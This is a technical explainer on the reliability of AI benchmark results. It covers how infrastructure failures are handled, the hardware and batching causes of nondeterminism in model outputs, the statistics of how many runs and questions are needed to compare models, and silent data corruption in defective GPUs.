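Memory and time limits affect which strategies work, so a test that imposes them partly measures efficiency. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can solve a problem on an ordinary computer in an hour, running out of memory or time is a fair failure. But the same limits can hide the agent's ability when the question is whether it can solve the problem at all. Before the run starts, the evaluator therefore needs to define in writing what counts as a fault.

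One clear way to decide which failures to retry and which to count is by whether the agent has begun work. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, retries failures during setup without scoring them, which is safe because the agent can't have caused them. Once the agent starts, the test counts timeouts and any damage the agent does to its environment, so an agent can't get a retry by breaking the machine.

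This rule is too strict for an attempt that ends because of a power cut or an API outage. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of how well models interpret recordings of brain activity, instead separates failures by cause. Its policy is to rerun verified infrastructure failures with the same inputs and limits, but to keep failures that come from the model's planning or code in the results. The *Accelerate Bench* evaluators likewise count running out of memory or time as the agent's failure.

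Software can apply such rules automatically. Harbor's *Configs* page lists errors that the program does not retry by default, including agent timeouts and safety refusals. According to the *Harbor evaluation* guide from Marin, an open project that builds language models, an error of an unclassified type makes the whole run fail, so that a software update cannot change the scoring unnoticed.

A run that times out can still pass. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has left behind, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of graded timeouts passed. In those runs, the agent had finished the work but had not stopped.

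The definition of an infrastructure error can affect a large share of the data. In their analysis of failures, Buchanan and colleagues set aside roughly 27% of the original attempts as infrastructure errors. With so many excluded, readers need to know how many of each model's attempts were excluded and why. An evaluator can also report each score twice, once counting every excluded attempt as a failure and once counting every one as a success. If one model still leads another when its own excluded attempts count as failures and the other model's count as successes, the exclusions cannot explain the lead.

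## Why working machines give different answers to the same question

The most obvious cause is random sampling. A model calculates a score y for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. Token i gets the probability

e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1, answer B has a probability of 70% and answer C has 30%. At T = 2, B falls to 60%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 84%. As T approaches zero, B approaches 100%.

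The draws come from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. In principle, an evaluator can make a model's answers repeatable by fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero. Companies that serve models over the internet don't always allow this. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting without warning. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message according to which only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that answers can vary even if the seed and the server's configuration code are the same.

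Setting the temperature to zero, where that is possible, doesn't remove the variation. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, running each task ten times per model with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. A model's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. When the researchers ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for serving many users quickly, its answers stopped varying. They suspected that the variation came from the way servers combine different users' requests, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the companies' servers.

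### How rounding can change a word

Most models do their arithmetic in 16-bit formats, which are fast but imprecise. In the common bfloat16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- If the small numbers go first, they make 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the chip rounds it up to 1.0078.
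- If 1 + 0.0016 goes first, the chip rounds the result down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which it also rounds down to 1.

In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

A model's scores come from many layers of long sums, so adding the numbers in a different order usually changes the scores slightly. These changes don't affect the text when one token is far ahead of the others, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% under one hardware set-up, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% under another. After one word differs, the rest of the two answers can become very different.

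To find out how common near-ties are, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, examined 2.6 million token choices by three small models. At about 1% of them, the gap between the top two scores was less than 0.1, which means that the first token was at most about 10% more likely than the second. Switching to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063. About 0.6% of gaps are smaller than that, and half of the changes go in the direction that favours the second token, so roughly 0.3% of tokens flip. The chance of at least one flip in an answer of L tokens is

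1 − (1 − 0.003)ᴸ

The chance of at least one flip is roughly 45% for an answer of 200 tokens and 95% for one of 1,000. Even the researchers' more careful predictions were typically about one and a half times the rates they measured, but these rough figures show why long answers rarely come out the same twice. More precise arithmetic reduces the number of flips in proportion to the rounding error but never eliminates them.

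### How server load changes an answer

Yuan and colleagues give a popular explanation for the changing order, which is that a GPU's many cores finish at slightly different times. If each core added its result to a running total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on these differences. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that this is not the main cause. GPU programs can add numbers in this way, but those that produce a language model's answers rarely do. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times typically gets exactly the same result every time. A whole server also gives the same outputs if it receives exactly the same requests together.

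But the requests are rarely the same, because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A small GPU program called a kernel carries out each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the batch size affects the order in which the kernel adds numbers. Suppose a kernel adds 100 numbers for every request. In a large batch, each core can take a different request and add its 100 numbers from first to last. In a small batch, that would leave most cores idle, so it is faster to divide each request's numbers among five cores, which add 20 each, and then combine the five subtotals. The chip then rounds at different points, even though it is adding the same numbers.

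An evaluator's results can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The evaluator can't see this, so the variation looks random. Servers that use TPUs or CPUs have the same problem.

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing "batch-invariant" kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. To test them, the company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With the default kernels, it got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

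Changes in wording often don't affect the score. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school maths problems to another Qwen model at temperature zero, under light, medium and heavy server load. The load changed the text of 790 solutions but only 33 final answers. Some of these answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Results are less stable on tasks that need longer answers, and Thinking Machines Lab's explanation fits the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found in agents' scores at temperature zero.

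### Different chips and lower precision

Splitting a model among more chips also changes the order in which numbers are added. With two chips, each adds up half of a long sum before they combine their subtotals, but with four, each adds up a quarter. Batch-invariant kernels don't solve this, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out, because they keep the order the same only for a given number of chips.

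Different types of GPU can give different answers because software libraries use different kernels for them, and because the circuits that multiply matrices round their intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU at temperature zero, the answer text differed on at least one of the three for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

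Yuan and colleagues measured how much these factors change scores. They tested four models at temperature zero under twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The table shows how far the scores of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, typically deviated from their average across the set-ups.

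| Arithmetic | AIME'24 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 9.2 points | 1.0 points |
| FP16, a more precise 16-bit format | 5.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 32-bit | 0 | 0.1 points |

The paper's abstract describes the first figure, 9.2 points, as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of fewer than three problems, and the variation was much smaller on the larger test. A model of the same size that doesn't write long chains of thought varied by only 1.7 points on AIME'24. Its answers are much shorter, so they contain fewer near-ties.

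Rounding also affects evaluations that use random sampling, because a slightly different probability can change which token the software draws. With the temperature at 0.7, the DeepSeek model's average over 16 runs typically deviated by 1.7 points across six set-ups. Over 64 runs, the deviation fell to 0.4 points, and 32-bit arithmetic was no steadier, with a deviation of 0.7 points. Repetition therefore reduces the noise from both rounding and sampling. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs if the evaluator has the resources, and using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero. 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the memory and time the model needs.

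### What repeatable answers cost

By late 2026, the two main open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, could both produce repeatable answers, but neither did so by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta. It works on recent GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and the developers have tested it on a few dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3.1. SGLang has a similar mode that also makes random sampling repeatable, so that answers vary between seeds but not between runs with the same seed.

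Both modes are slower than normal serving, because the server can no longer use the fastest kernel for each batch. Estimates of the cost vary widely:

| Measured by | Software | Time compared with normal serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | vLLM with the company's kernels | 2.1 times, or 1.6 times after an improvement |
| LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) | SGLang | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
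| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | SGLang's and vLLM's own modes | 1.7 to 10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

The first two tests used a small model on a single GPU. Xin and colleagues used larger models on four GPUs, and some of their biggest slowdowns came from servers receiving requests faster than they could process them.

On a shared server, one user's request for a repeatable answer can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one such request forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this is why companies mostly use the feature for debugging and verification rather than for ordinary service. It proposes generating tokens normally, checking them against a calculation with a fixed order, and redoing any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches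 to a fixed size, so that the ordinary kernels always work the same way.

Detent is faster because many of the ordinary kernels are already batch-invariant. Answers change because the server switches between these kernels as the batch changes, so Detent fixes the choice in advance. In tests on the same school maths problems, its accuracy was within about half a point of SGLang's repeatable mode, a difference well within the noise. If these results hold up in wider use, lost speed will no longer be a strong reason for evaluators to avoid repeatable answers.

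### What repeatable answers are good for

Repeatable answers don't make a score more accurate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 500 questions right. A run with one seed might score 58%, and ten more runs with the same seed would also score 58%. All eleven runs contain the same lucky and unlucky draws, so their agreement can make the result look more precise than it is. The evaluator needs runs with different seeds to estimate the model's average performance. Recording the seeds lets the evaluator reproduce each run later.

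Another problem with setting the temperature to zero is that it changes what the evaluation measures. If C is correct in the earlier example, the model gets the question right 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 but never at a temperature of zero. The score at zero is the right measurement only if the model's users will also set the temperature to zero.

Repeatable answers are much more useful for finding faults, because healthy machines must then give exactly the same answer and any difference needs an explanation. Replay, which repeats a computation to look for faulty hardware, relies on this.

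Machines usually have to match closely to give identical outputs. Xin and colleagues guarantee identical outputs only with the same model, type and number of GPUs, software version and Detent settings. Cooper and colleagues, however, wrote kernels for a model's main matrix multiplications that gave identical results on all three of their GPU types. With these kernels, different chips agree on those multiplications as long as each chip does its arithmetic correctly. Other parts of the model still used ordinary kernels, which caused one answer in the whole set of tests to differ.

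The inputs also have to be identical, and differences are easy to overlook. Llama-3.2, one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested, automatically puts the current date in its prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different date from others, and up to 37.6% of the answers differed for that reason alone. For an agent, the evaluator would also have to replay the same tool results, since a web page or a running program can change between attempts.

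An evaluator who uses a model over the internet usually can't control the kernels, the batches or the choice of machine. Checks that require this control are mostly limited to the companies that run the servers and to evaluators who run open models on their own hardware.

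## How many runs are needed on fault-free hardware

When all the machines work, a few runs are usually enough to estimate how well a model would do on new questions of the same kind, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. But showing that one model beats another by one point can take dozens of runs of each.

### Splitting the variation in a score

Suppose a model has probability p of getting a certain question right. Each attempt scores 1 or 0, and the variance of the score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, 0.09 for one it gets right 90% of the time, and zero for one it always gets right. The within-question variance, w, is the average of p(1 − p) over all questions. The between-question variance, b, is the variance of p across questions.

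For example, if p is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half, then w is 0.09. Every question's p is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so b is 0.4², or 0.16. The sum w + b always equals m(1 − m), where m is the model's average score. Here the sum is 0.25.

Averaging a question's marks over R runs divides w by R but leaves b as it is. Averaging over N independently chosen questions then divides both by N. The variance of the final score is therefore

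(b + w/R) / N

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the model's true average on questions of this kind. An evaluator who cares only about these N questions can leave out b because the questions are fixed, so the variance becomes w/(RN).

Take a test with 100 questions, b = 0.15 and w = 0.05, which fits a model that scores about 72%.

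| Runs | Standard error for new questions | Standard error for these exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Unlimited | 3.9 points | 0 |

Five runs of this test take 500 attempts. Using those attempts to ask 500 different questions once each would have halved the standard error for new questions, to 2.0 points.

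N has to count independent questions. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and these are not independent because a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages.

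An evaluator needs at least two runs to estimate b and w. If a model solves a question in three of five runs, the obvious estimate of its within-question variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. This estimate is too low on average. Multiplying it by R/(R − 1), here 5/4, corrects the bias and gives 0.30. Averaging the corrected estimates over all questions gives w. Subtracting w/R from the variance of the questions' average scores gives b.

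Run-to-run noise can be estimated much more precisely from the marks on individual questions than from the final scores of the runs. In Wang's simulated test of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five final scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the question-level marks.

Educational testers have long split scores this way, using what they call generalizability theory. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* applies the theory to AI evaluations and explains why it misses systematic bias. If something lowers a model's scores by the same amount in every run, neither b nor w will reveal it.

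### How far repetition can narrow an interval

Going from one run to an unlimited number divides the variance for new questions by

1 + w/b

In the example, this ceiling is 1.33, so the standard error can fall by at most 13%.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the ceiling for 16 models. They ran each model five times with each of two prompts on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. LeetCode's judge marked the 15,840 solutions. The median model's ceiling was 1.34, so no amount of repetition could narrow its confidence interval by more than 14%. The largest possible narrowing was 23%, for Gemini 3 Flash, and the smallest was about 2%, for Qwen-Turbo. The second prompt gave similar results.

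The gains were small because the models were consistent. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, and repeating those problems adds almost no information. The researchers note that the ceiling would be higher on a test with more problems of medium difficulty. It would probably also be higher at a more usual temperature than the 0.3 they used for most models.

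Agents can vary more from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs for one agent that averaged 34.4% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This implies a w of about 0.11, roughly half of the total variance, so repeating runs could narrow the interval by up to 29%.

But some agents are very consistent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so only 35 had mixed results. Its score, averaged over four attempts per task, had a standard deviation of 1.01 points. Treating all the attempts as equally likely to succeed would have given 1.75 points.

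Consistency also varies between models on the same test. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data science, gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results on a given task hardly changed between attempts, while GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. An evaluator therefore can't safely use one model's w for another model.

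Small tests give only a rough estimate of how much repeated runs can help. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports five extra runs of one model configuration on 29 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 65.5% of the variance in single-run scores, with a 95% interval from 38.9% to 84.6%. At 65.5%, repetition could narrow the interval for new tasks by at most 19%, but given the uncertainty in that estimate, the limit could be anywhere from 8% to 38%.

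### Why pooling all the attempts misleads

In the example, five runs of 100 questions give a standard error of 4.0 points for new questions and 1.0 point for these exact questions. Treating the 500 marks as independent results would wrongly give √(0.20/500), or 2.0 points, which is half the correct figure for new questions and twice the correct figure for these exact questions.

It is too small for new questions because five attempts at one question give little information about any other. If the model always gives the same answer, the last four attempts only repeat the first. It is also too large for the exact questions tested, because it treats stable differences in difficulty as chance.

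Zhou and colleagues found almost the same errors in real data. The pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems in the test. For GPT-4.1, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, but it should have been 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the 99 in the test. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

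### Choosing the number of runs for one model

Miller recommends adding runs until w/R is much smaller than b, because further runs will then hardly change the standard error for new questions. In his example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b = 1/12 and w = 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. More runs can bring the reduction close to two thirds, but no further.

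A w/R of one tenth of b is small enough to bring the standard error within 5% of its floor. That takes 20 runs in Miller's example but only four for a model like the median one in Zhou and colleagues' study.

Abbas and colleagues use Miller's rule for the repository of evaluations they maintain for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. They first run a model ten times on 100 randomly chosen questions. From this pilot they calculate both variances and choose the number of runs for the full evaluation. A pilot with only two or three runs gives a rougher estimate. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the ceiling on the other half, and were typically off by about 0.2. That is a large error for a ceiling of only 1.34, but the estimate is still accurate enough to show that a hundred runs would be unnecessary.

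Cost matters too. If a new question costs c and one attempt costs a, then a test with N questions and R runs costs N(c + Ra). For a fixed budget, the variance for new questions is lowest when

R = √(wc / ba)

With w/b = 1/3, five runs are best if writing and checking a question costs as much as 75 attempts. With the ratio of 0.28 that Zhou and colleagues measured, it would have to cost as much as 88. Because runs come in whole numbers, a second run is worthwhile only when a question costs more than about seven attempts. Zhou and colleagues give a threshold of about 3.5 attempts, but that is where the formula gives R = 1.

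An evaluator should therefore use every available question before repeating any. After that, any further spending can only go on more runs, and the exact number then matters little. If five runs seem best but questions turn out to cost ten times as much as expected, the interval is only 1.3% wider than it could have been, and if they cost a tenth as much as expected, it is 9% wider.

If the model answers a multiple-choice question in its first token, the evaluator can remove w without repeated runs by using the model's probability for the correct letter as the mark. In Miller's example, this reduces the variance as much as an unlimited number of runs would. The method doesn't work if the model reasons before it answers.

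Setting the temperature to zero usually leaves some run-to-run noise, and it may also increase b. Miller considers a true-or-false test with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If temperature zero removed all the run-to-run noise, the model would always get a question right when its success probability was above one half and always wrong otherwise. The between-question variance would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature. The evaluator would therefore gain nothing over that single run, and could no longer reduce the variance with more runs.

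When only the exact questions in the test matter, the evaluator can set a target and calculate how many runs will meet it. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) suggest in *ReliableEval* that an estimate should be within 1 point of the true value at least 90% of the time. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of R runs meets this target when 1.645 × 1.5/√R is at most 1, which takes seven runs. However, they designed the target for changes in prompt wording, and seven runs with the same wording would not show how much another wording would change the score.

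### Detecting a difference on the same questions

Suppose an evaluator runs two agents R times each on the same questions, and each agent's single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ. Each agent's average score then has a variance of σ²/R, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/R and a standard error of σ√(2/R).

By convention, evaluators call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors. If the agents are equally good, this happens by luck 5% of the time. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the test only half of the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. If δ now stands for this difference in points, rather than for a chance of error,

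δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/R)

Solving for R gives the number of runs of each agent:

R = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the agents in their study. The standard deviations of the agents' single-run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
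| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. At the study's average of 426,000 tokens per attempt, running two agents 36 times each on 500 tasks would use about 15 billion tokens. Many published comparisons use only one run of each agent. With σ = 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

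The evaluator needs to know σ to use the formula. An estimate of σ from ten scores is typically off by about a quarter, which changes the required number of runs by about half. The marks on individual questions give a much better estimate, since σ² is w/N.

Agents' scores vary this much partly because two attempts at the same task soon take different paths. For one agent, the attempts typically diverged at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through. Setting the temperature to zero delayed this only to the 56th token. In one case, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the model looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

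Other tests of agents have needed similar numbers of runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six pairings of a coding agent with an open-weight model. Detecting the largest gap between any two pairings would take about 20 runs of each. The largest gap between two agents using the same model was smaller and would take about 66 runs of each to detect. When the researchers compared two such agents on the average of three runs, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs.

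All these calculations treat the questions as fixed. With 36 runs, an evaluator can show that one agent scores a point higher on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but the lead may not hold on 500 other bug reports.

### Paired comparisons and new questions

To learn whether a lead would hold on new questions, an evaluator can compare the models question by question with a sign test. Suppose two models each take a 500-question test once. The first gets 60 questions right that the second gets wrong, and the second gets 45 right that the first gets wrong. They get the same mark on the other 395, so the first model leads by 15 questions, or 3 percentage points. If the models were equally good, each of the 105 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the typical lead would be √105, or about 10 questions. The actual lead is about 1.5 times that, below the conventional threshold of 1.96.

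With several runs, the variance of the difference for new questions is

(d + w₁/R + w₂/R) / N

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two models' within-question variances, and d measures how much the gap between their success probabilities varies from question to question. It is zero if the second model is exactly two points better on every question, and large if each model is good at questions the other finds hard.

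Suppose that both models have the variances from the earlier example, b = 0.15 and w = 0.05, and that their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9. Then d is 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.03. With 100 questions, the standard errors for new questions are as follows.

| What the evaluator estimates | 1 run | 5 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 4.5 points | 4.0 points | 3.9 points |
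| Difference, if each model gets its own questions | 6.3 points | 5.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Difference, paired on the same questions | 3.6 points | 2.2 points | 1.7 points |

Five runs reduce the standard error of one model's score by 11%, but reduce the standard error of the paired difference by 38%. Pairing removes most of the question noise, so most of the remaining noise is run-to-run noise, which repetition reduces.

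Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found this pattern in real evaluations. In paired comparisons, run-to-run noise was usually larger than question noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a model that scores about 50% needs a lead of 11 points to be significant if the evaluator neither pairs results by question nor averages over repeated runs. Doing one of these reduces the required lead to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

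Averaging repeated runs helps most when the models being compared are closely related. Wang trained two versions of a model in different ways from the same starting point and compared them on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from run-to-run noise was about six times that from question noise. Averaging 36 attempts per task would make the two equal and let the evaluator detect differences about a quarter as large as with one attempt.

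These results seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that repetition helps little because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured the ceiling for one model's score on new problems, where differences in difficulty count in full, while Wang measured the gap between two models' scores, where those differences largely cancel out. The first and last rows of the table describe the same models on the same questions.

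Temperature also affects run-to-run noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run-to-run noise was larger at 0.8, while total noise stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues ran most of their models at 0.3, close to the lower of these temperatures.

Even paired comparisons over repeated runs can't separate models whose scores are very close. Zhou and colleagues compared neighbours in their ranking this way, and 12 of the 15 differences were not significant, including those among the top three models. They had only 99 problems, and five runs of each model had already removed most of the noise that repetition can remove.

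Wang also gives a quick rule for published scores. With one run of each model, the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one score, √(m(1 − m)/N), where m is the score and N is the number of tasks. For two models that score about 50% on SWE-bench Verified, this is 2.2 points, so a lead must be at least 4.4 points to be significant. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the lead must be at least about 12 points.

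### Choosing questions and runs together

Miller combines both kinds of noise in one formula. To detect a difference of δ on new questions 80% of the time, an evaluator needs

N = (1.96 + 0.84)²(d + w₁/R + w₂/R)/δ²

If d is 1/9 and there is no run-to-run noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller gets 1/9 from an example with a correlation of 0.5, but this is an arithmetic error. The correct value is 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 730 questions. Most agent tests have far fewer questions than that.

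The formula also gives the smallest difference that an existing test can reliably detect. With 198 questions, d = 1/9 and within-question variances of 1/6, that difference is 13.2 points with one run of each model and 7.5 points with ten. It would be 6.6 points with unlimited runs.

If d is zero, meaning that the gap between the agents is the same on every task, Miller's formula becomes the one Bjarnason and colleagues used. Their run counts would then also apply to new tasks. In practice, the gap varies from task to task. With 500 tasks and d = 0.03, no number of runs can reliably detect a difference smaller than 2.2 points on new tasks. For two closely related models, like the pair Wang studied, the limit would be about 1 point.

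With enough runs and questions, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, whether or not it matters in practice. The average can also be the wrong thing to compare if users can check answers and keep trying, which is the case Pass@k measures. Wang imagines one model that has a 10% chance of solving any question and another that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average, but only the first will eventually solve every question.

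### Rankings of many models

A ranking compares many pairs of models, and some pairs are almost bound to have close scores. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 105 maths problems three times in each of four set-ups. In 10 of 12 cases, the single-run ranking ordered at least one pair of models differently from the three-run ranking. Averaging two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, and the researchers recommend two runs as a default.

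That recommendation is probably too optimistic. The three-run ranking is itself an estimate, and it includes both runs from any two-run average, so the two rankings would often agree even if both were wrong. The standard error also fell by only about 5% between one run and three, whereas it would have fallen by 42% if all of the uncertainty had come from run-to-run noise.

Singh et al. (2026) show in *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* that much of a longer ranking can be luck. They used three runs per task to rank 102 teams whose agents planned simulated astronomical surveys. Only 18 of the 101 gaps between neighbouring teams were larger than 1.96 standard errors. The places of the top ten teams were fairly certain, but a typical team between 31st and 60th place could have finished anywhere in a 20-place range. Singh et al. suggest reading the middle of the table as groups of similar teams.

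Some comparisons have a further source of noise that repeating the evaluation can't reduce. "Agent evolution" methods improve an agent automatically by rewriting its prompts or stored notes and keeping the versions that score best. Each time a developer uses such a method, it produces a different agent, and some of these agents are better than others. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, therefore add a second variance, τ² (tau squared), for the differences between the agents that one method produces:

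R = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(τ² + σ²)/δ²

Each of the R runs here reruns the whole method from the start and then tests the new agent. Testing one agent a hundred times would reduce σ² but leave τ² unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues measured both variances for seven methods, using more than 2.1 million attempts. They also collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the new method typically beat its strongest competitor by 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size would take about 5 runs of each method on a test of spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench. A quarter of the published leads were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a 1.2-point lead on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs. Only 6 of the 171 results were averages of more than one run of the method. In the researchers' simulations, choosing the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench from one run of each was correct 33% of the time,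 compared with 25% for a random guess.

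## What silent data corruption is and how far it can move a score

The run counts so far assume that the hardware works. If one accelerator is silently defective, more runs only measure a wrong score more precisely. How wrong the score is depends on how often the chip makes errors, how many of those errors affect the final answers, and how much of the evaluation runs on that chip.

### Why a chip can be wrong without reporting it

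*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) gives three main causes of lasting faults. Some chips leave the factory with a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed. Others have a weak spot that fails early in use, and others wear out as their transistors and wiring degrade. A damaged point in a circuit may be stuck at 0 or 1, or it may become slightly slow, so that the chip sometimes reads a result before that result is ready. A slow circuit can work at one voltage or clock speed and fail at another, which makes a lasting defect look intermittent.

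Cosmic rays and other particles can also flip a bit without damaging the chip. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes silent errors from this cause as comparatively rare at ground level. A bit flipped during a calculation usually affects only the answer in progress. A bit flipped in the stored numbers that make up the model can affect every later answer until the software loads a fresh copy. A lasting defect in the chip can affect every run.

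Servers protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which store a few extra bits alongside the data. The most common codes can repair one wrong bit and detect two. They can catch a number that changed after it was stored, but not one that was calculated incorrectly. If an arithmetic unit calculates 3 × 4 as 13, the memory stores 13 with the correct extra bits for 13, and every later memory check passes.

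### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

The best evidence about real faults comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters that had silently corrupted calculations. Ten had failed a stress test based on real workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs.

A quarter of the faults showed up in testing before the GPUs entered service, another quarter within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. A cluster that passed every test when it was new may therefore contain defective GPUs a year later.

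The first errors occurred in many kinds of calculation. Four GPUs failed in ordinary matrix multiplication, four in a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, and three in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. The other 12 failed in six other kinds of kernel.

The researchers then tested several number formats on the four GPUs that had failed at matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in the 16-bit formats that most models use, but three failed in 32-bit arithmetic and three in 64-bit. High-precision circuits are larger, which may give them more places to fail. Four GPUs are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that running an evaluation in 32-bit arithmetic to make its answers more repeatable could move the work onto circuits that are more likely to be faulty.

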